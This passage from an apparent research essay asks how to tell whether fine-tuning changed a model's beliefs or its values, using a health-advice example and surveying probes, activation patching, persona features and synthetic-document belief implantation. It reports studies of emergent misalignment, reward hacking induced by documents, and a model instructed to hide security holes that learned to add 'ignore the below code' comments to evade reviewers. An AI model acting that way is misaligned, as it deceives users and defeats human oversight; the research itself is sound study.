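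Uniformity means that one way of reading the model should work across subjects. A probe for illness alone can't meet this standard, so the company might train a general probe for truth and apply it to both "This patient is seriously ill" and "This gas leak is dangerous". It is uncertain whether models have a general direction for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that the direction can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. Laubrock found that probes trained on newspaper articles ranked chat messages the wrong way round, so a probe trained on doctors' letters might give wrong results on users' messages.

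The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief. Suppose the company raises the signal in the new model until the probe reads 0.10 instead of 0.023. If the signal is a belief and the error weight hasn't changed, the model should return to its old advice about visits and about keeping a dose of the drug ready, and it should give the nurse a higher figure. If only the advice about visits changed, the signal would look more like a tendency to write "see a doctor".

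Herrmann and Levinstein admit that use is hard to test, because what a model does with a true belief depends on what it is trying to do. An honest adviser and a deceitful one both benefit from knowing who is ill, but they will say different things. So the company has to assume something about the model's values to test for a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how a belief should change during training. Even if the old and new versions each contained a state that met all four standards, the company would still need a reason to treat the second state as the same belief held with less confidence. A belief could also appear or disappear with no change in any probe's reading. For example, the models that answered questions about negated statements badly contained accurate information but didn't use it, so the information failed the standard of use until post-training connected it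 to the answers.

### What would count as a desire

The standards for desire are less developed. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses two proposals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that a desire must represent something, have effects, and largely obey common-sense generalisations about desire. The main generalisation is that a system tends to do what would bring about the thing it desires if its beliefs were true. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder gives a longer list, which includes tendencies to believe that the desired thing is good, to attend to reasons for it, and to notice information that bears on it. Some items on his list, such as pleasure, are hard to look for in a language model, but a system needs only enough of them, not all.

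Three of the standards for belief carry over to the health model's error weight without much trouble:

- Coherence: if a missed illness counts as much as 19 needless visits, and a needless visit as much as two needless phone calls, a missed illness should count as much as 38 calls.
- Uniformity: the same weight should apply to other illnesses.
- Use: on the value explanation, raising the signal from 4 to 19 should restore the old advice for both the original symptoms and the unrelated illness. It shouldn't affect how often the model recommends keeping a dose ready.

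Accuracy has no counterpart for desires, because a desire doesn't have to match the facts. One could instead require that a desire stay the same when the evidence changes. For example, learning more about a patient should change the credence but not the error weight.

The company has no labels for training a probe to detect the model's error weight. Hospital records show who was ill, but not how much weight the model gives to missing an illness. Chalmers argues more generally that probing doesn't obviously reveal a model's goals unless we have independent information about them. The company could label prompts by the error weight they state, but a probe trained on those labels would probably detect which instruction the model had been given, not the weight it uses by default.

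### Contents without attitudes

Chalmers worries more broadly that current methods are better at finding what a model represents than at finding the model's attitude towards what it represents. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that redescribes a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers who applied one to Claude 3 Sonnet found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge. This result shows that the model can represent the bridge, but not what it believes about the bridge or whether it has any desires about it.

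Finding "the patient is seriously ill" represented in the health model doesn't show what attitude the model has toward that claim. The model might believe it, might be following a user who wrote "Suppose this is meningitis", or might be representing what the user fears. In principle, it could want the patient to be ill. Training the probe on more patients wouldn't help unless the examples also varied the model's attitude, and whoever labeled them would need to know that attitude in each case.

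Friedman and Duede add a possibility that is harder to exclude. People sometimes accept a claim, in the sense of acting on it for some purpose, without believing it. The health model might accept "this is not serious" as a working assumption for brief replies while its credence in serious illness remained 0.10. Philosophers distinguish the two by what changes them. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. So the company could tell the model that the user is about to spend a month far from any hospital, which makes waiting more dangerous without making illness more likely. If the reading then rose from 0.023 to 0.10, that would suggest that the model had accepted the lower number without believing it.

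### Transferring a signal between versions

A stronger test, called activation patching, is to copy the suspected credence signal from the old model into the new one and see whether the old advice returns. The company would run both models on the same message, swap in the old signal partway through the new model's computation, and let the new model finish. It would then do the same with the suspected signal for the error weight. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that patching between versions shows where information takes effect while a model is running, which may not be where fine-tuning changed the weights.

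| Visits after transferring the credence signal | Visits after transferring the error-weight signal | Visits after transferring both | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 31% | 68% | The belief changed |
| 31% | 68% | 68% | The value changed |
| 47% | 51% | 68% | Both changed, to a credence of 0.053 and an error weight of 8 |
| 68% | 68% | 68% | Each signal contains the product of the odds and the weight |
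| 31% | 31% | 31% | The signals are wrong, or something else changed |

Copying a signal from the old model is more informative than turning it up in the new one, because raising either signal far enough brings back the old advice, whichever one had changed. If the value alone had changed, raising the credence from 0.10 to 0.35 would still restore the old rate of visits, and the company might wrongly conclude that the belief had changed. Copying the old credence would have no effect, because the new model already has it.

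The test assumes that the two signals are separable, so the company can replace one without changing the other. A network that combined them early might have only their product to transfer, which would give the fourth row of the table. The test also assumes that the new model uses a transferred signal as the old one did. If fine-tuning had changed how the model turns its estimate into advice, transferring the correct signal could still give a wrong result. A hybrid can also behave unlike either version. If the company's hybrid advised a visit 85% of the time, more often than either version did, the transfer would have disrupted the model.

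A suspected signal can also be the wrong one. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) studied a model that fine-tuning had made much more accurate. Transferring a set of coordinates that might have carried the improvement raised the original model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Transferring the main differences between the two versions' activations raised it to 73.0%. The health company would probably see the same contrast. Copying whatever differs between its two versions should bring back the old advice under any of the explanations, so a success wouldn't show which one is right.

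The company could make the test more demanding by transferring a signal from a different patient. Suppose the new model is reading about someone with a 2% chance of serious illness, and receives the old model's credence signal for someone with a 50% chance. It should advise a visit 95% of the time if its error weight is still 19, and 80% of the time if the weight has fallen to 4. Without the transfer, it would do so only 8% of the time. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) shows why this stricter test is useful. A transfer that slightly shifts a model's probabilities without changing its top answer has affected the model, but may not have carried over the computation. If the model's advice to visit became more frequent by the same amount whichever patient the signal came from, the company shouldn't call the signal a credence.

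### Where fine-tuned behaviour resides

When a language model writes a reply, it uses the key-value cache, a stored record of how it processed the earlier text. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) ran a large transfer experiment with this cache. They fine-tuned three small models on 12 tasks, then had each original model write replies using its fine-tuned version's cache, and vice versa.

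When the original model was given the fine-tuned model's internal record of the prompt and the reply so far, habits of style, such as always answering in German, mostly transferred. So did broader dispositions, including misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original never did. With the fine-tuned model's record, the original gave them 4.8% of the time. New skills, such as extracting data in a fixed format, mostly did not transfer.

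A whole record contains everything the model has worked out about the conversation, so transferring it can't separate beliefs from values. The position of the change can help narrow down the explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice or extreme sports, much of the shift in the predicted words came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. Because each position in the text can draw only on earlier ones, whatever fine-tuning changed there can't have been an estimate about a particular user. It could still have been a general belief about users, a value or a persona. If the health company found most of its model's change in the same place, it could stop looking for a new interpretation of these symptoms.

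Loos and Eberle warn that their models were small and that they mainly used a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. With heavier training, the models seemed to rely less on the stored record.

### Persona directions

Researchers have also compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found directions linked to emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used a sparse autoencoder, trained on the base model of GPT-4o, to look for features that could push the original assistant towards misalignment. The researchers named the most effective one, feature number 10, the "toxic persona" feature after finding that quotations from morally questionable characters activated it most. In ordinary chat data, it responded strongly to prompts that tried to get round restrictions by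 giving the model a different character.

This is better evidence than a probe alone, because turning the feature up changed what the model did. But the choice of features calls for some caution. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used a similar comparison and cancelled out shifts that came only from training on a particular subject. It ranked the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most, then selected among them by hand, favoring those whose descriptions mentioned things such as harmful content, deceptive language or a mocking tone. This method is likely to find an unpleasant persona if there is one, but it may miss a less striking change that matters as much.

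The feature also doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed the model's beliefs or its values. It may only represent who is speaking when the model reads a villain's words in a novel, but it helps determine what the model says when it writes its own reply. The same signal might therefore carry both a belief about which character is speaking and that character's values, so copying it from one version of the model to another would transfer both.

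### MENTIS

In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) ask what belief changes under alignment. They compared four pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The first model in each pair had been trained to follow instructions, and the second had been trained further on people's preferences between answers. For each prompt, they found the direction at every layer in which a small change would most increase the probability of the first word of the expected answer. They call this direction a belief, and they use "torsion" to mean how much the model's internal directions turn from one layer to the next.

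Across 18 concepts, preference training changed torsion more for those labelled normative, such as justice, than for those labelled factual, with average shifts of 1.74 and 1.47 on the main measure. This difference doesn't establish that the training changes values more than beliefs about facts. The pattern has exceptions, including war, which the benchmark labels factual but which had the largest shift of any concept. The labels also describe what a prompt is about, so they don't show whether the model's beliefs or its values changed. A model could form a new belief about which laws are just, or come to care less about justice, and either might change its torsion for "justice".

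Their definition of belief also covers both the model's credence in illness and its error weight, which the health company wants to separate. A direction that makes "wait" more likely could work by lowering either one.

Saha and colleagues say that their "belief" isn't a human-like mental state, and that they haven't shown that the changes in torsion affect behaviour. For individual prompts the shifts were tiny, between 0.002 and 0.008 on a baseline of about 0.97 to 0.99. Comparing a model with itself gave a shift of less than 0.0001, so the shifts weren't just numerical noise. The company might best use the method to choose which layers to try first in a transfer experiment, since the peak ranged from about layer 14 in Mistral to about layer 30 in two of the other models.

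### Whether behaviour has to supply the labels

Friedman and Duede object that we can't identify internal states without relying on behaviour. The network's parts don't come labelled, and the company called a signal "credence" because of how it affected the advice, the doses and the nurse's figure. If behaviour fits several interpretations, the same ambiguity may return when we use it to label internal states.

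The objection is partly right. Suppose the company finds two separate signals whose sum determines how readily the model advises a visit. It could label them as a credence of 0.10 and an error weight of 19. It could also divide all the odds of illness by 4.75, multiply the weight by 4.75, and label the same signals as a credence of 0.023 and a weight of about 90. The advice fits both sets of labels equally well. But if fine-tuning then lowers the first signal and leaves the second alone, the credence falls under either set. The company can therefore learn which signal changed without knowing its true scale, provided that the scale is the same before and after fine-tuning.

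We still need to determine which of the two signals is the credence and which is the error weight, meaning how much weight the model gives to missing an illness. Chalmers describes two principles that philosophers use to decide what a state represents: what information it carries and what the system uses it for. Together, they help distinguish the signals. A credence should rise when the user mentions a worrying symptom and affect every decision that depends on whether she is ill, including how many doses to keep. An error weight should stay the same when she mentions the symptom, and should also affect advice about other illnesses. Someone could swap the labels, but would then have to say that the model gives more weight to missed illness whenever a user mentions a fever, and that this weight determines how many doses a clinic needs even when no patient's health depends on that number.

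Lewis allowed his interpreter to use the physical facts about Karl for much the same purpose, and Friedman and Duede don't reject such evidence. They cite neuroscience research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt, and when they tested those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism. The researchers used the fish's behaviour to work out where to look, and then learned something from the mechanism that they hadn't learned from the behaviour alone.

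A rival interpretation of the health model could still pass all of these tests, but only if it fit the same signals, responses to evidence, effects of each transfer, and advice. Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius would then begin to seem fair.

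## Tests on models whose training is known

Each of the tests so far rests on assumptions the company can't check on its own model, because it doesn't know what fine-tuning changed. But it could first try the tests on models whose training it knows. Suppose it takes two copies of the old model, trains one to expect less illness and the other to care less about missing it, and gives both to an analyst who doesn't know which is which. If the analyst's method identifies them correctly, the company has some reason to trust what the same method finds in its deployed model.

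This works only if the training changed what the experimenters meant it to change. They know what text the model learned from, but they can't tell from that alone whether a model that has read a great deal about how rare an illness is now believes that it is rare. Researchers have put some effort into finding out.

### Implanting a belief

The most developed way of giving a model a chosen belief is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on invented documents that treat a claim as true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the procedure. Applied to the health model, it would run as follows:

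1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In this world, only 23 in a thousand people with the original symptoms are seriously ill, and a large survey of clinics has recently shown it.
2. Extract the key facts from the description.
3. For each fact, have a language model list the kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbook chapters and news reports. The model then plans particular documents of each kind and writes them.
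4. Have the model criticise and revise every document.
5. Train the health model on the documents as if they were more pretraining text.

Wang and colleagues usually trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents. They found that revising the documents helps only modestly. They had first thought it made a large difference, because a bug had made the unrevised documents unusually poor.

The documents don't need to show an assistant advising anyone. This makes the method useful to the company, because its own training conversations rewarded the answer "wait" directly. If a copy trained only on documents starts telling users to wait, it is probably because it learned the statistic.

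Wang and colleagues loosely define believing a fact as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts. They tested this with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a side-by-side comparison in which the model read full descriptions of the true and false versions and chose the more likely one. The models' answers agreed with most of the implanted claims but not the most absurd ones, and the side-by-side comparison was the hardest test to pass. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem, but it chose the real law when shown both descriptions.

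### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, put implanted beliefs through much more demanding tests. They put 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, into a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Some were invented events from before or after the end of the model's training data, some were subtle technical errors, and some were plainly absurd. They compared training on synthetic documents with using a persuasive system prompt and with directly editing the weights that store a fact.

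One test of whether a belief spreads used tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. For example, a model taught to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F had to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Models trained on documents containing the claim and models given it in a prompt both passed, except when the claim was absurd. Models that had been edited directly mostly failed.

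The prompt did much worse than training on documents when the claim was challenged. The researchers told models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models with a persuasive prompt often gave the claim up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Letting a Qwen model reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference to six claims instilled by training on documents.

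Probes gave a more mixed result. An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model that had learned 20 false and 20 true claims from documents, each time testing the probe on a claim left out of its training. This probe picked out most of the false claims, but it missed all the invented events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it.

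The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the strict probe may have used traces of that wording to catch the claims. The researchers therefore do not conclude that the model secretly disbelieved those claims. The company should expect the same problem, because an analyst could sort its copies perfectly just by detecting which ones had been trained on invented documents.

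The claim that 23 in a thousand such users are seriously ill, when the real figure is 100, should be fairly easy to implant because it is plausible and doesn't contradict common knowledge. But Slocum and colleagues tested whether models treat a claim as true or false, while the company needs a credence to fall from 0.10 to 0.023 and stop there. A copy that came to think none of these users was seriously ill would pass most of their tests and still have the wrong credence.

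### When experimenters train against the test

Training on synthetic documents must be repeated for every new set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the tags, and tested it on claims it had never seen. They counted a success when the model acted on the claim without mentioning where it had come from. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000.

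The model still sometimes wrote "the provided facts state that" before using a claim, which suggested that it was following an instruction. So Sutradhar and Roger added a second stage that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without naming its source. This raised the success rate further, but they acknowledge that it also made the rate harder to interpret, because a model can learn to stop mentioning the tags without believing what is inside them.

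They therefore also looked inside the model, using a method that translates its internal activity into the words it leans towards. Words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up often when the original model read a false claim in the tags, but hardly appeared in either trained model. This is better evidence of belief than the models' not mentioning the tags, because the reward didn't directly target this internal change. But when challenged, the trained models gave up such claims more readily than models trained on documents about a single claim.

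Sutradhar and Roger also report that models trained on one claim with ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. The new method largely avoided this. If implanting a statistic had the same side effect on the health model, the copy would differ from the old model in more than that one belief, and the method being tested might detect the wrong difference.

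### A belief combined with a goal

The tests so far concern beliefs alone, but Wang and colleagues also ran a small experiment that combined an implanted belief with a goal. They instructed a model to hide security holes in the code it wrote for users, and trained it on documents claiming that human reviewers always skip code beneath a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model almost always tried to insert a security hole, and after this training it sometimes added one of these comments. We would expect this on Davidson's account of action, since adding the comment makes sense only for someone who wants to hide something and thinks reviewers will skip the code beneath the comment.

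Yet when the model compared the claim with the truth, it nearly always identified the claim as false. Putting the claim in the system prompt also worked, without any training. So the model relied on the claim to pursue an end, as it would rely on a belief, but rejected the claim when comparing it with the truth. This looks more like the acceptance that Friedman and Duede distinguish from belief. Alternatively, the documents may merely have linked the comment with code that nobody should read.

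The instruction in this experiment gave the model its goal. A more realistic version would train the goal as well. Sutradhar and Roger mention that Marks and colleagues have used models built with synthetic documents to test auditing methods, but a simple case shows what a trained goal would add. Suppose the health company writes documents saying that raters give high marks for recommending a glass of water, mentioning sleep, and telling users to wait. It then rewards the model only for the first two. If the model also starts telling users to wait, a natural explanation is that it believes the documents and has come to want high marks.

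A rival explanation doesn't require the model to want high marks. The documents describe three habits together, so training that strengthens two of them may bring out the third as part of the same character. The company could test between the two explanations by adding a fourth habit to the documents, such as recommending vitamins, which raters often see and always mark down. A model that wanted high marks should avoid it, while a model that had learned the habits as a group might recommend vitamins too. The company could also tell the trained model that raters have stopped rewarding advice to wait. If the model then stopped giving that advice but kept mentioning the glass of water, its belief about raters was probably what had caused the advice.

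### From reactions to beliefs about the self

The form of the training data doesn't reliably show what fine-tuning changed, even though documents seem likely to change beliefs and examples of conduct seem likely to change values or habits. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking, but training on them could make it more or less common. This preliminary result suggests that text written as a factual report can change a model's behaviour by changing its beliefs about itself.

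In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a person's core beliefs about herself shape her reactions, what she notices, how she explains events and whether she tries. They wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone with one of six such beliefs might react: that she is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of each. They then trained ten open models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion weights, on about 343 reactions from one belief at a time. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained words that named the belief.

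An inventory of 96 situations, each followed by six replies, one for each belief, measured the effect. A model's choice was the reply to which it gave the highest average probability per token. Nine clinicians who didn't know the intended answers matched 79.5% of the replies to the right belief, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. The inventory includes matters that the training reactions did not cover, such as coping, memory and explanations of events. On these, training raised the share of chosen replies that expressed the trained belief by 14 to 24 percentage points.

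Wu and colleagues ruled out several dull explanations:

- Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not reproduce the shift.
- The third of the items whose wording had the least in common with the training text still shifted by 15 points.
- The models didn't just become gloomier or more cheerful. When a model picked a reply with the trained tone, it picked the trained belief about half the time, when an even spread over three beliefs would give a third.

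The effects also reached other tasks. The researchers gave models factual questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. Models trained on reactions that fit the belief of being incapable chose that option 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, on questions that both could answer correctly. Models trained on the belief of being worthless were less likely to state a need of their own. But the belief of being unlovable had no clear effect on behaviour, and one measure moved in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction.

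### Whether "belief" is the right word

Wu and colleagues call a pattern of responses a "belief" if it behaves as the theory says a belief does. This definition is too broad for the health company, which wants to tell beliefs from values.

Training could have produced the "I don't know" result either by lowering the model's confidence in its answers or by making it more averse to errors. If a wrong answer counts w times as much as admitting ignorance, and the model has a credence c that its answer is right, it should answer when (1 − c) × w is less than 1. With a credence of 0.90 and a weight of 5, the product is 0.5, and the model answers. If training lowered the credence to 0.75, the product would be 1.25, and the model would say "I don't know". The product would also be 1.25 if the credence stayed at 0.90 and the weight rose to 12.5. The result is therefore ambiguous in the same way as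 the health model's, even though this study was designed to implant beliefs. Stated confidence changed with the tone of the trained belief, whichever belief it was, rather than falling most, as one would expect, in the models trained to think themselves incapable. This is slight evidence against a lower credence.

It is also doubtful that the trained belief was about the models themselves. Their judgements about "Jordan", a person who never appeared in the training data, shifted about as much as their judgements about themselves. Someone who comes to believe that she is incapable doesn't usually conclude that someone else is too. The models may instead have learned what reaction to expect from whoever is speaking or described.

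When the researchers subtracted how likely each reply was after the bare request "Say something", the shift in one Llama model fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. This correction may have removed part of the effect it was meant to isolate, because a model's general belief about itself would make some replies more likely in any setting. But the same result would appear if the model had only become more likely to produce certain sentences.

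Describing a suitable persona in the prompt, sometimes with a few of the training examples, reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Wu and colleagues take this to show that the effects come from the belief and not from fine-tuning itself. The result fits the persona reading of emergent misalignment at least as well. When an actor is asked to play someone who has lost confidence in himself, we don't usually say that the actor has lost confidence too, even if he plays the part convincingly. The strongest support for "belief" would be a model that responded to evidence, for example by growing readier to answer after seeing that its last 50 answers were right. The study didn't test for that.

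One of its control results should worry the health company more than the main finding. The researchers trained three models on emotionally neutral reactions, in which the model spoke as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When these models replied to 40 messages from users in distress, two of them suggested seeking help less often than before, by 33 and 23 percentage points. The neutral reactions expressed none of the six beliefs. The researchers attribute the drop to training the models to speak as a person, since people recommend a doctor less often than assistants do. The health company's conversations could have had a similar effect if their writers used a chatty style.

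### Answers that shift for other reasons

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) shows that the content of training data can be a very poor predictor of its effects. Terry trained one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using fewer than a hundred examples for each. He predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal, and asked both to rate their support for nine political causes or positions from 0 to 9.

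Both copies moved far from the original model in much the same way, with no clear lean to either side. Both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. They often rated the US immigration enforcement agency 0, where the original had rated it 5. Since the two datasets had opposite content but similar effects, the cause was probably something they shared. Terry suggests that the models may have simply learned to voice opinions, because the original usually said that an AI has none. They may also have become less coherent. When asked to explain a rating of 1 out of 9 for gay marriage, one copy sometimes replied that it had meant to say 9.

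The coastal copy shows that the southern copy's support for gun rights isn't good evidence that a taste in sports had spread to politics, though it might have seemed convincing on its own. The health company needs the same kind of comparison, with a second copy trained on equally brisk conversations that tell users to see a doctor. If that copy also became careless about gas leaks, the advice to wait in the original training conversations wouldn't be the reason.

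Answers can also shift without training. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between opposing statements, had them debate or read at length, and asked again. They report that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, and Grok 4's by 27.2% after it read political texts. The models' choices of action also shifted, by 40.6% and 23.3% respectively.

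"Belief" is again a loose name for what changed. Geng and colleagues define a stated belief as a "stated preference on a statement or proposition", and their questions include whether to support gun control and whether to comply with a risky request. A model that changes its answer might have learned a fact about guns, come to care more about liberty, or given way to a persistent opponent. The weights stayed the same throughout, so only the conversation had changed. If the health company also gave its model a longer system prompt or a memory of past chats when it released the new version, either could have produced the new advice. The company should compare the two versions in fresh conversations with identical prompts.

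### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained some models on a belief and others on a preference, matched them on behaviour, and then tested whether a blind method could tell them apart. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* comes closest. It compares training on liberal and conservative conversations with implanting facts through documents. The political shifts were weaker on questions further from the training topics but still affected a separate task about gender bias. The paper compares how far the effects of each kind of training spread, but it does not show whether anyone could tell from a finished model which kind it had received.

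The health company could run the missing experiment with copies of its old model. Every copy should read synthetic documents and practise on decisions, with only the numbers differing between copies, so that an analyst cannot sort them by the format of their training. The documents give the share of people with the original symptoms who are seriously ill. The practice decisions concern other illnesses and always state the chance of illness, so the copies can learn an error weight from the answers without learning anything about the original symptoms.

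| Group | Share seriously ill, in the documents | Error weight behind the practice answers | Expected chance of advising a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief changed | 2.3% | 19 | 31% |
| Value changed | 10% | 4 | 31% |
| Both changed | 5.3% | 8 | 31% |
| Neither changed | 10% | 19 | 68% |

The documents should also lower the odds of illness for more and less worrying versions of the symptoms. Otherwise the groups would give different advice to some users, and the analyst could sort the copies without a special method. The company would adjust the amount of training until the first three groups gave the same advice across the whole range of symptoms. The fourth group shows what the training does when it changes neither number. If that group also recommended visits less often, the company would have to revise the materials before going on.

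In the simplest trial, the company could toss a coin to assign each of 20 copies to the belief group or the value group, using newly written documents and decisions every time. The analyst receives the old model and the 20 copies and says which number changed in each. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. Later trials could add the other two groups, and copies trained only to write "wait", to test whether the method can also identify a mixture or a habit.

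The company would need to check that the training had worked, using a different method from the one being tested. It might use the nurse's question to confirm that the belief group expects less illness, and then ask the analyst to rely on a probe or a transfer of internal signals. If it kept retraining the copies until they gave the nurse the right figure, her question would lose much of its value as evidence, as Sutradhar and Roger's success rate did.

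With a perfect score, the company would know that the method could tell copies that read a lower figure from copies that practised with a lower weight. It still wouldn't know that the method could tell changed beliefs from changed values, because a copy in the value group might have picked up a belief instead, such as that missed illnesses usually turn out to be treatable later. The company could make this less likely by stating in some of the practice decisions how much harm a delay does, though the model could still learn some other belief that fits the decisions.

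The copies would also differ from the model the company cares about, which learned from conversations rather than from documents or stated odds. To narrow that gap, the company could train two more copies on edited versions of the original conversations. In one version, every answer would say that the user can wait because the problem is rarely serious. In the other, every answer would say that the user can wait because a visit would probably be a waste of time. A method that had passed the earlier trials could then show whether the stated reason determines what changes. If it found a lower credence in the first copy and a lower error weight in the second, the company could learn a good deal about its own model by rereading the training answers. If it found the same change in both, as we might expect from Terry's two sets of teams, the reasons given in those answers would be poor evidence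 of what the model had learned.
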